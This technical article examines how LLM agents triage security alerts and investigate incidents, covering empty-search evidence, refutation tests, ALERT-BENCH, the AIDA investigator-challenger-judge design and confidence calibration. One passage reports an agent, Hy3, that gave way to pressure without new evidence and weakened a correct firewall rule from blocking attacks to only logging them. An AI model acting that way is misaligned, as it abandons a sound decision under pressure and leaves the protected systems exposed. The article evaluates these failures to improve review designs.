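Some output formats don't show whether a search was completed. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), the model receives a set of logs and must return an empty JSON object if it finds no data theft. This works in a benchmark because the researchers know which logs the model received. In a SOC, the same empty reply could follow a complete search, a failed one or none at all.

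A report template can require one of four results instead:

| What happened | What to report |
|---|---|
| The search covered the relevant hosts and period, and the control query worked | Not found in these sources |
| The search covered only some of them | Not found in these sources, with the gaps listed |
| The query failed, or the control query returned nothing | Search failed |
| Nobody ran a search | Not searched |

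Ordinary software should fill in as much of this as it can from the tool calls. *SecLog-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models infer an attack's progress from logs, found that they don't yet reliably withhold a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient. An instruction can help. For example, the triage prompt that Tsegai and colleagues used includes a warning that a lack of corroborating events is not enough to close an alert.

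The distinction can also have legal consequences. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021) describe a fictional company whose logs show no outgoing data during a ransomware attack. Sophisticated malware can edit logs, so the company cannot treat the lack of an entry as proof that nobody took data unless it also sent copies of the logs to a central server. When the details of an intrusion are uncertain, the guidelines call for assessing the risk based on the worse scenario.

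### How much an empty search lowers the probability

An empty search is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let p be the probability, before the search, that another host contacted the address. Let d be the probability that the search would find such a contact if there was one. After an empty search, the probability of a contact is

P(contact | empty) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The formula assumes that the search never returns a false match, which is reasonable for an exact address.

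Suppose p is 20%, a figure chosen for illustration. If a contact is equally likely to come from any host, a search that covers 700 of 1,000 hosts has a d of 70%. If the contact could also have happened at any time in the past two weeks, but the logs go back only one, d falls to 35%. Here is what would happen in 100 such cases, 20 of which involve a contact:

| d | Contacts found | Empty searches | Contacts missed | Probability of a contact after an empty search |
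|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 86 | 6 | 7% |
| 35% | 7 | 93 | 13 | 14% |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The last row is a search with no coverage, which leaves the probability unchanged. Running the 70% search again wouldn't help either, since it would miss the same 300 hosts. To lower the probability from 20% to 1%, d would have to be about 96%.

The 70% figure is probably too high, because attackers don't choose hosts at random. Mandiant describes attackers who target routers and hypervisors partly because security tools often can't run on them. If the 300 uncovered hosts include the machines an attacker would prefer, the search would find fewer than 70% of contacts.

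A team can estimate d by making harmless connections from, say, 20 randomly chosen hosts and counting how many appear in the SIEM. If 14 do, the estimate is 70%, but with so few tests the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The probability left after an empty search would then be between about 3.5% and 11.5%. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (2026) describes a broader version of this test, in which the security company Picus simulates attacks and measures whether they generate logs and alerts.

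### Evidence the model didn't see and evidence it misread

Closing an alert as harmless is also a claim that nothing was found. That claim can be wrong because the model never saw the attack or because it mistook the attack for normal activity. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides figures for both.

Canale simulated a company of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's published descriptions. Conventional software combined suspicious signals into alerts. It passed each alert to a language model, along with up to 25 of the most recent events behind it and some background, such as a person's job and usual hours. The model labelled each alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review". A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

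The main comparison used 114 alerts from one simulated run, 65 of which contained an attack event. The model saw at least one attack event in 59 of the 65, and the cut-off removed every attack event from the other six. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31. The cut-off could therefore account for at most six wrongly closed alerts per model, far fewer than misreading did.

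The split isn't exact, because a model might have seen one attack event while the cut-off removed others that would have made the attack obvious. Missing background information about people and machines also reduced the share of attacks that still had an open alert after flash-lite's triage, from 30% to 21%.

But access to more evidence didn't solve the problem. Gemini 4 closed 18 of 46 attack alerts (39%) when it could look up further events, compared with 36% when it couldn't. Canale also trained a small model for the task. About 99% of the events it cited on real attacks belonged to the attack, but it closed 16% to 27% of the attack alerts, depending on the training method.

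A citation check would not have caught these errors. Neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from its evidence.

Several alerts can concern the same attack, so closing one alert doesn't always hide the attack. The run contained 73 attacks, and the conventional software raised no alert for 34 of them. Of the 39 it detected, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 and flash-lite for 17. So with either model, more attacks went unseen because they never reached the model than because the model dismissed them. In a real company, the conventional software could miss even more, because Canale's simulation logs every system and real companies don't. The simulation also has far more attacks than a company of that size would face, and these counts come from a single run.

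The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer can tell them apart by opening the saved input for a wrongly closed alert and looking for the attack event. If it isn't there, the team has to change what the model receives. But sending everything is a poor solution. *SherAgent* limits how many filtered log results it keeps, and raising the limit above three made its filtering less accurate. In *SecLog-Bench*, uncompressed logs from several sources made it harder for models to locate the key evidence.

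If the event is there, more data is unlikely to help, and the team should restrict what the model may close. Canale tried a rule that let flash-lite close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. Wrongly closed attack alerts fell from 31 to 17, and lost attacks fell from 17 to 11, but analysts received 4.6 more false alarms a day.

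## Testing whether the evidence supports the interpretation

In the *witness* practice case, an agent could correctly cite the clean workstation's connection to the internal proxy at 172.16.4.10 but wrongly report it as external command and control, which is contact with an outside server that sends an attacker's instructions to malware. Addresses that begin with 172.16 are reserved for private networks, so the proxy can't be an outside server.

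To catch such errors, *witness* runs refutation tests, which look for evidence that a claim is false. Somebody has to write each test before its result is known, and each type of finding has its own tests. The program rejects a claim of external command and control if the address is private. It rejects a claim of injected code (malicious code hidden in another program's memory) if the memory scanner malfind ran on that machine and reported nothing for that process.

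A test has three possible outcomes:

- **Corroborated:** the program looked for the refuting evidence and did not find it.
- **Refuted:** the program found the refuting evidence, so it rejects the claim and logs the attempt.
- **Unavailable:** nobody has run the tool that would settle the question. The program rejects the claim for now and names the tool to run.

A claim of injected code is refuted on the clean workstation, where malfind ran and found nothing, but the test is unavailable on a compromised workstation where nobody ran malfind. Results from one machine never count for another. The agent also has to test the process its citations are about, because otherwise it could cite records for one process and run the test on a harmless one.

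"Corroborated" means only that the claim passed the tests somebody thought to write. "Refuted" has limits too. The malfind test treats an empty result as decisive, which is reasonable only if malfind would have detected the code. The address test refutes only the claim that 172.16.4.10 was an outside server. It doesn't rule out that the machine was involved in the attack, because an attacker's traffic can leave through a proxy, as it did from the compromised workstation in the same case.

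The developer has tested the address rule only on false claims. The rule rejected 168 claims that called an internal address an external command-and-control server. Neither workstation had a direct connection to an outside address, so the practice data can't show whether the rule would accept a true claim.

### A refutation test for claim 5

Claim 5 is that the traffic from FS-07 was theft of backups. The obvious rival explanation is a scheduled backup job, so a team could write this test for all findings of data theft:

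An approved job refutes the interpretation if it matches the transfer's source, account, destination and start time, and its log shows about the same amount of data.

A backup job scheduled for two in the morning isn't enough to explain the traffic to 203.0.113.10, since someone who had stolen the svc-backup password might choose that hour because backups run then. A job that writes to a server inside the company would not explain the traffic either. Evidence that the destination was approved should come from somewhere other than the backup software, such as a contract with a storage company, because an intruder who controls the software could change the destination.

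| What the reviewer finds | Outcome | What to do with claim 5 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved job sent 2.1 GB from FS-07 to 203.0.113.10, starting at 02:14 under svc-backup | Refuted | Withdraw it |
| The schedule and job logs are complete, and no job matches | Corroborated | Report that no scheduled job explains the transfer, and test other explanations |
| A matching job was due, but its log is missing | Unavailable | Leave it open and look for the log |
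| Nobody can get the schedule tonight | Unavailable | Leave it open and ask the backup administrator |

Writing down the conditions first makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. An agent that has already concluded that a theft occurred could find the matching job and decide that the attacker imitated it. That is possible, but it is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

Passing this test would not prove theft either. An administrator might have copied the files by hand while moving the company to a new storage provider. Until somebody rules out such explanations, the report can describe the traffic as an unexplained transfer of 2.1 GB to an outside address. That is probably enough to justify blocking the address.

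New evidence can also overturn a result. Suppose no job matches on 13 November, but three days later the backup administrator produces a ticket for a one-off copy. The team reruns the test and marks claim 5 as withdrawn, with the date and reason, but keeps the old wording visible. The revalidate command in *witness* does this for every accepted finding and never deletes the original. However, none of the tests supplied with the program can yet change from corroborated to refuted when someone adds evidence, so the developer has tested such retractions only with a finding type made for the purpose.

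The main drawback of tests written in advance is that they cover only explanations somebody anticipated. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a more flexible system in which models propose hypotheses during the investigation. Each hypothesis must be testable by a check it could fail, and a separate Analyst agent must approve any new sign of an attack before it enters the shared record. The investigation stops when the hypotheses run out or when the evidence forms a coherent account of an attack with no gaps left to pursue. Coherence seems a risky reason to stop, because the account of theft from FS-07 was also coherent before anyone looked at the backup schedule.

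### ALERT-BENCH: five ways to organise an investigation

Many agents have a model question a conclusion without fixing a test in advance. Tsegai and colleagues measured how well this works in an October 2026 study. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. The attack caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts. They tested five methods, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

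| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
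| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from the study's other figures.) The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most attacks.

Empty search results explain a good part of these errors. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, and Direct-Prompt dismissed 80%. Some of these alerts may have been harder to search for, so the empty results may not have caused every error. But the agents had no step for checking whether they had searched enough before closing an alert.

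The habit of dismissing an alert after an investigation finds nothing is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five methods, 937 of 1,148 such dismissals (82%) were correct, since most alerts are harmless. The other 211 were all missed attacks, but a manager who sampled closed alerts would see a mostly accurate agent.

The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. They made about as many tool calls in both cases, and with four of the methods, fewer of the searches before a dismissal returned anything.

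#### Asking the same model to reconsider

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both review their decisions in the conversation that produced them. In both cases the review did more harm than good:

| Method | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 0.669 | 0.371 |

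Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification lost attacks it had already caught, and the number it caught fell from 121 to 67. Because the two methods failed differently, telling the model to be more cautious, or less, would not fix both.

A more likely problem is that the reviews added little evidence. In 74 of the 95 decisions that Self-Refine changed, it had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the same material.

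Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found something similar outside security. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors in total. A second review in the same session had an F1 of 0.217, compared with 0.286 for one review in a fresh session that contained only the finished text. But a single review in the original session reached 0.271, not significantly worse than the fresh-session review. A new session may help, but there is clearer evidence that repeating a review in the same session does not improve results.

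### AIDA: separating the investigator, challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid these problems. It divides the work among four components, which share an append-only log called the Investigation Ledger:

1. The **Strategist**, a language model, decides what to search for.
2. The **Executor**, which is ordinary code, runs each search. It records whether the search returned records, returned nothing or failed.
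3. After at most five tool calls, the Strategist has to commit a thesis. This is a proposed verdict with a confidence value and citations to the evidence.
4. The **Adversary**, a model working in a separate context, receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the ledger. It can then object that the evidence contradicts the thesis or that specific evidence is missing, but it can't run searches itself.
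5. The **Judge**, also a model, weighs the thesis and the objection against the evidence. It gives a verdict or names the evidence that the Strategist should look for in another round. It must decide by the third round.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence of harmlessness or after a thorough enough investigation.

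The Judge's prompt words the last condition more loosely, allowing a dismissal if the alert's contents show no sign of attack tools, scanning or anomalous behaviour. That works for noisy attacks, but an intruder who logs on with a stolen password may trigger an alert that looks ordinary.

In one of the study's examples, an alert reported that the user rebecca.blake had logged on to a mail server from an internal address. The Strategist found seven logons in three minutes, attributed them to a script, and proposed escalation with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary objected that all seven had succeeded, that none came from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

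But nobody confirmed that a mail program was running on that machine. Someone inside the network with the right password would also have produced seven successful logons. The Adversary had shown that the thesis lacked support, which is enough to reject a claim of attack but doesn't show that the activity was harmless.

### What the AIDA experiments found

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts (7) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts (230). The five simpler methods escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. Most of the extra escalations were real attacks, and only 12 of AIDA's 230 escalations were false alarms.

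Pooling the simpler methods would not have done as well. If a team had escalated every alert that at least one of these methods escalated, it would have sent its analysts 342 alerts, including 199 of the 225 attack alerts and 143 harmless ones. It would have missed the other 26 attack alerts.

AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.016 for the cheapest method. Its false alarms would be a bigger burden in a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer than in this test. At the test's false-alarm rate, 10,000 harmless alerts would produce about 117 needless escalations.

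#### Which parts of AIDA helped

To find out where the improvement came from, Tsegai and colleagues removed parts of AIDA and ran each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack. These are the results as counts:

| Version | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
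| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system. Adding the challenge and judgement steps removed four false alarms but used more than five times as many tokens. The only clear statistical difference was between the full system and the version without a Judge. Apparently, a model asked to find fault finds too much when it also makes the final decision.

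The main test supports the same conclusion. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but in all 31 cases it dismissed a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. With GPT-4.1, it also never requested another round, so the option to do so had no effect on the headline result.

Most of the gain in catching attacks therefore probably came from how the Strategist investigated. Its prompt already includes instructions to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones return little. It averaged 4.79 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. A team with a small budget might try those instructions before it pays for a second and third model.

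#### Limits of the test

Web scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, with 126 from guessing directory names on a web server and 94 from probing WordPress, a website program, for weaknesses. The Strategist's prompt includes a warning that for scanning, the alert itself may contain the only evidence. The researchers had also adjusted their prompts using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts but only one of the other five. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a rate, but the overall 3.1% miss rate mostly measures how well AIDA recognises web scanning.

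Some alerts may have been impossible to classify from the logs. Three of the seven missed attack alerts had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number.

A second scenario from the same collection of logs had more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts and had a precision of 0.905, so about one in ten escalations was a false alarm. In the missed case, an attacker requested many web addresses in quick succession. The Strategist searched for an address that appeared only once, so it found only the alert it had started with. The Adversary and Judge read the same incomplete evidence and accepted the Strategist's verdict, so the separate reviews didn't catch the error.

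The choice of model also matters, though size is a poor guide to performance. On the 300-alert sample, AIDA's F1 was 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B, and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. Extra rounds corrected seven of GPT-OSS's decisions and made none wrong, but they corrected 18 of Llama's and made 33 wrong. A team that changes the model should therefore repeat the test.

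### Agents that rerun tools against their own findings

AIDA's Adversary can criticise only the evidence already in the ledger, so its objections are limited by what the Strategist chose to look for. Some forensic agents can collect new evidence against their own findings. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) describes three that did well in a competition.

TRUDI tests its starting assumptions. In one case, its briefing contained planted indicators, meaning false traces of an attack. At its 54th tool call, TRUDI searched for them, found nothing and correctly rejected the briefing. Such checks are useful in practice because the first account of an incident is often wrong. But the rejection rests on an empty result, so a reviewer should ask for a control query to confirm that the search could have found the indicators if they were there.

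Protocol SIFT++ has a Skeptic that reruns forensic tools to try to disprove the findings of its Investigator. During an independent rerun, the system withdrew its finding of a rootkit (malware that hides inside the operating system), which it had earlier marked as confirmed. The apparent rootkit was a symbol artifact. Memory-analysis tools use symbol tables to identify what each part of memory contains, and a faulty match can make normal code look suspicious. A rerun with the same tool and the same faulty table would repeat the error, so the Skeptic has to vary the method to catch such mistakes reliably.

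*mulder* has a separate phase, called Alternative Narrative, just before the report. The agent forms rival explanations and searches for evidence against its main account. It also lists the tools it could have used but didn't, and the evidence sources it indexed but never cited. For FS-07, such a list might show that the agent never opened the backup logs.

Software checks that the agent completed certain steps, such as running the coverage audit, and sends the agent back a limited number of times if it hasn't. The software can't judge whether a rival explanation is serious or feeble. Some errors also remain after the phase. In three runs on a public practice case, Claude Opus 4.6 had a median false-positive rate of 10%, counting claims that the official answers contradict. The developer hasn't published scores without the phase, so it's unclear how many errors the phase removed.

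| Agent | What it tries to disprove | How it gets new evidence | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUDI | The briefing it started from | Searches for the traces named in the briefing | Could the search have found them? |
| Protocol SIFT++ | The Investigator's findings | The Skeptic reruns forensic tools | Did the rerun change the tool or its settings? |
| *mulder* | Its main account of the incident | Searches for counter-evidence and lists unused tools and sources | Did it test the most likely rival explanation? |

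The evidence for all three mechanisms is mostly judges' comments on individual runs. SANS Institute advises buyers to ask whether an agent has ever retracted a finding and to ask for the log. But a retraction can be a mistake. Self-Refine changed its decision 95 times, and 79 of those changes replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. So buyers should also ask how many of the retracted findings were false.

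### Can a second model be talked out of a correct refutation?

*witness* does not use model reviewers because, according to its developer, a second model "can be talked out of a correct refutation". A coded test gives the same result however persuasive the agent's argument is.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry. It tested agents by blaming them for problems they hadn't caused. In one case, an SQL injection attack had reached a company's orders database, and the agent had correctly turned on a firewall rule to block it. The agent was then told that its rule was breaking the online checkout. The models Qwen-3.8-Max and Hy3 at first refused to weaken the rule without seeing a missing log that would show whether this was true.

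Qwen held to that. Hy3 received no new evidence either, but the test's control loop kept returning its refusal as unfinished work. Under that pressure, it eventually lowered its standard of evidence and changed the rule from blocking attacks to only logging them. This is one case, and the models were acting as agents, not reviewers, but a reviewing model that has to keep answering the investigator's objections would be in much the same position.

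AIDA mostly avoids that situation. The Adversary never sees the Strategist's reasoning, and the Strategist can't reply before the Judge decides. The 31 correct reversals suggest that this kind of review can help, but they don't show that the Judge would resist a bad argument, because it never faced a strong objection that was wrong. It overturned the thesis in all 31 cases where the Adversary's stated strength was 0.8 or more, and upheld it in the other 1,216, where the strength was 0.2 or less.

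Using a different model as reviewer may also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors, which were planted in software and documents rather than security logs.

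Coded tests have the opposite weakness, because no argument can overturn a refutation, even a wrong one. If a team applied the private-address test to all command-and-control findings, the test would reject a true report that an attacker was controlling other machines through a compromised server inside the network. A model might detect that the rule didn't fit the case.

A separate model is most useful for suggesting rival explanations and missing evidence, especially ones that no existing test covers, but any question a query can settle should be settled by the query. In the FS-07 case, a reviewing model might suggest a scheduled backup, but the job's log would determine whether claim 5 holds. If the test refutes the claim, the agent should have to produce a new record to reopen it, because a model might wrongly accept a more persuasive argument from the same records.

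Some teams save money by sending only certain verdicts to a second model. Zane, in a thesis on a Wazuh triage agent called WARDEN, has a challenger review a verdict only if the alert is severe or the agent's confidence is low. This sensibly limits cost, but it would probably have skipped the rebecca.blake alert. That alert had a severity of 3 out of 15, and the agent proposed a wrong verdict with 0.95 confidence. The mistake would only have wasted an analyst's time, but a confident dismissal of a real attack would also skip review if the alert had low severity. It is therefore safer to have the challenger also review a random sample of confident dismissals.

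## Stating confidence and counting independent evidence

Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a second model works only if the confidence figure means something. For claim 1, an agent that reports 95% could be confident of three different things:

- **What the record contains.** The stored entry has this account, address and time. A field comparison settles this.
- **What happened.** The account svc-backup really did log on then. This also depends on whether the server's clock was right and whether anyone altered the log.
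- **Why it happened.** An attacker was using the account. This depends on what else could have produced the same record.

An agent that has matched every field may attach 95% confidence to the sentence "an attacker logged on", although the match supports only the claim that a logon occurred.

### One percentage for a whole report

Suppose a careful analyst gives the six FS-07 claims these chances of being true: 99%, 97%, 98%, 85%, 50% and 10%. The average of 73% is misleading because the decision to disconnect the server depends on claim 5, which has only a 50% chance of being true, and the phishing claim is probably wrong.

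The chance that every claim is true can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one is true, so here it is at most 10%. Multiplying the six figures gives 4%, but that is right only if the claims are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) shows how far off multiplication can be. Suppose two steps depend on the same coin flip, so each has a 50% chance of success and the product is 25%. If both need heads, the chance that both succeed is 50%, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. It is better to state confidence for each claim separately.

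### Labels tied to completed checks

A label is more useful than a percentage when another person can verify that it was earned. Four are enough for most reports:

| Label | What somebody has completed | FS-07 example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Opened the cited records and compared every field the claim needs | Claim 1, including event number 4624 |
| Derived by query | Compared the query with the claim, rerun it and checked its coverage | Claim 3, corrected to 2.1 GB; claim 4, limited to 700 hosts |
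| Inferred | Tested the most likely rival explanation | Claim 5, if no approved backup job matches |
| Unresolved | No check yet, or one that did not settle the claim | Claim 6; claim 2 until somebody matches the session identifiers |

The label "observed" covers only what the log contains. An unresolved claim should include the reason it is unresolved, because "nobody looked" and "the log is missing" require different follow-up. The agent can't raise a claim's label just by being more certain of the claim.

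Intelligence agencies have a longer history with this problem. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts seven levels of likelihood:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
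| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also give a confidence level, such as "high confidence", which reflects the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For claim 5, an analyst might write: "The transfer was probably theft. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the backup schedule is complete but nobody has asked about manual copies."

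Separating likelihood from confidence has not worked very well. In a critique written in 2019 and released in 2024, NIU, the intelligence community's university, complained that the 2007 version of the standard never defined the confidence levels, that agencies used different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The same factors affect both scales. NIU calls it nonsensical to write that an invasion is almost certain and then claim low confidence in that judgement.

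Labels based on checks avoid much of this, since a second reviewer can see whether somebody ran the query. But a reader can't tell from "inferred" how likely the explanation is. It is sensible to use the four labels throughout and add a likelihood term only to inferred claims.

### Measuring calibration on closed cases

If an agent does give percentages, a team can find out whether they are any good. An agent is calibrated if, among all the findings it marks 90%, about 90% turn out to be correct, and likewise at every other level. To measure this:

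1. The software saves each confidence figure when the agent reports it.
2. The team picks closed cases at random, including alerts that the agent dismissed. Otherwise the agent's missed attacks never enter the count.
3. A reviewer decides whether each finding was correct, without seeing the confidence.
4. The team groups the findings by stated confidence and compares each group with its accuracy.

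Suppose an agent marked 40 findings as 90% likely and 30 prove correct. Its accuracy is 75%, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points. With 40 findings, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 60% to 86%. That excludes 90%, but the gap could be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The interval also assumes the findings are independent, so it should be wider if all 40 came from three incidents.

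Findings that nobody can settle need a separate count. Dropping them silently probably flatters the agent, because they tend to be the hard ones.

Pooling easy and hard findings can hide overconfidence about the hard ones. Suppose the agent also marked 40 simple field values 90% likely and got all 40 right. The pooled accuracy is then 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, which is only 2.5 points below the stated confidence, although the agent is still badly overconfident about the hard findings. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found overconfidence on difficult tests and underconfidence on the easiest across 11 models. A security team should therefore measure calibration separately for interpretations and copied values.

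Two summary figures are common. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the groups, weighted by the number of findings in each. The Brier score works on individual findings:

BS = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where n is the number of findings, cᵢ is the confidence in finding i, and yᵢ is 1 if the finding was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the example, each correct finding adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the score is (30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 40 = 0.21. The ten errors account for nearly all of it.

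If the agent had assigned 75% confidence to every finding, its calibration error would have been zero, but its Brier score would still have been 0.19, and the confidence figures wouldn't have helped a reviewer find the ten errors. An agent that assigned 90% to the correct findings and 10% to the wrong ones would have had a Brier score of 0.01. A team therefore needs to check both whether an agent's confidence figures are accurate on average and whether wrong findings get lower ones.

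### How models perform

The clearest evidence on agents comes from software repair. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a fresh agent running the same model to inspect each solution and estimate the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ranking score |
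|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a correct solution gets a higher estimate than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The estimates were close to useless for deciding which solutions to inspect, though these models are about a year old and newer ones may do better.

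Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally. A standard statistical correction cut the error to 0.01 without that instruction. Such a correction fixes the average estimate but can't improve a poor ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates.

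*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently higher than the actual success rate, but concluded that the scores are useful for ranking cases. Lin and colleagues tested four models and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

Security studies have found similar results. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports and found them inconsistent and overconfident. Examples and extra training only partly helped. In Canale's alert-triage study, the stated confidences of the two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. Answering 50% every time would also score 0.25.

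Searching for evidence may inflate a model's confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small model got wrong with and without tools. On one set of general-knowledge questions, its average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.86 without tools and 0.97 after training to use web search. On mathematics problems, training to run code lowered confidence in wrong answers, for example from 0.97 to 0.89. It isn't clear whether searching a SIEM would raise or lower confidence. Xuan and colleagues class SQL with the code tools because it gives exact feedback, but an agent that retrieves logs is also gathering partial evidence from outside, as it would in a web search.

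Training can make an agent's stated confidence more informative. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding a small agent for confidence that matched the final outcome raised its ranking score from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It still had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which is the judgement a reviewer of a single report needs.

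### When two sources count as one

Agreement is the other common reason to feel sure of a finding. How much it should add depends on whether the sources could have been wrong separately. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂

where L is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if there was an attack than if there wasn't. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4 (20%) and each of two alerts is four times as likely in an attack. One alert raises the probability to 50%. A second, independent alert raises it to 80%. If the second alert is computed from the same log entries as the first, its L is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

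A SIEM often raises several alerts from the same log. In the benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, one detection rule fires on a web server's 400 error and another fires on repeated 400 errors from the same source. An attack that triggers both rules produces two alerts from one log. The repetition may be informative, but the second alert is no further evidence that the log is right.

Forensic tools that share code can share its faults. *Testing digital forensic data processing tools* (2020) describes a test disk on which a program from SleuthKit, a widely used open-source toolkit, left two files out of its full listing without a warning. Many other forensic products use SleuthKit internally, so an investigator who checked the listing with one of them could have missed the same two files again.

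Models share errors, even when different companies built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily make a vote among them more reliable.

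In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether an attempt would succeed before any work began. The models agreed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were correct.

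Models may also agree because they received the same incomplete evidence. In the study by Yun and colleagues, for example, both readers guessed the same missing link. The reviewer should trace each source back to the original record of the event, then check whether one fault could make both sources wrong.

The firewall records, a SIEM alert about a large upload and a dashboard showing 2.1 GB count as one source for claim 3 if they all come from the firewall log. A byte count recorded on FS-07 would be a second source, though an intruder who controls the server could alter it. An invoice or access log from whoever runs 203.0.113.10 would be a third.

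### Zhang's test of conflicting tools

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, measured what models do when some of their tools are wrong. The models had to sort network connections from a public 2017 dataset into normal traffic or one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors each gave an answer and a confidence: two trained classifiers, an anomaly detector that could only separate normal from abnormal, and a set of simple rules.

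Zhang then corrupted one, two or three of the detectors so that they gave the same wrong answer, labeling attacks as normal traffic and normal traffic as a randomly chosen attack. The model received the detectors' answers and could name a type or abstain. Abstentions counted as errors.
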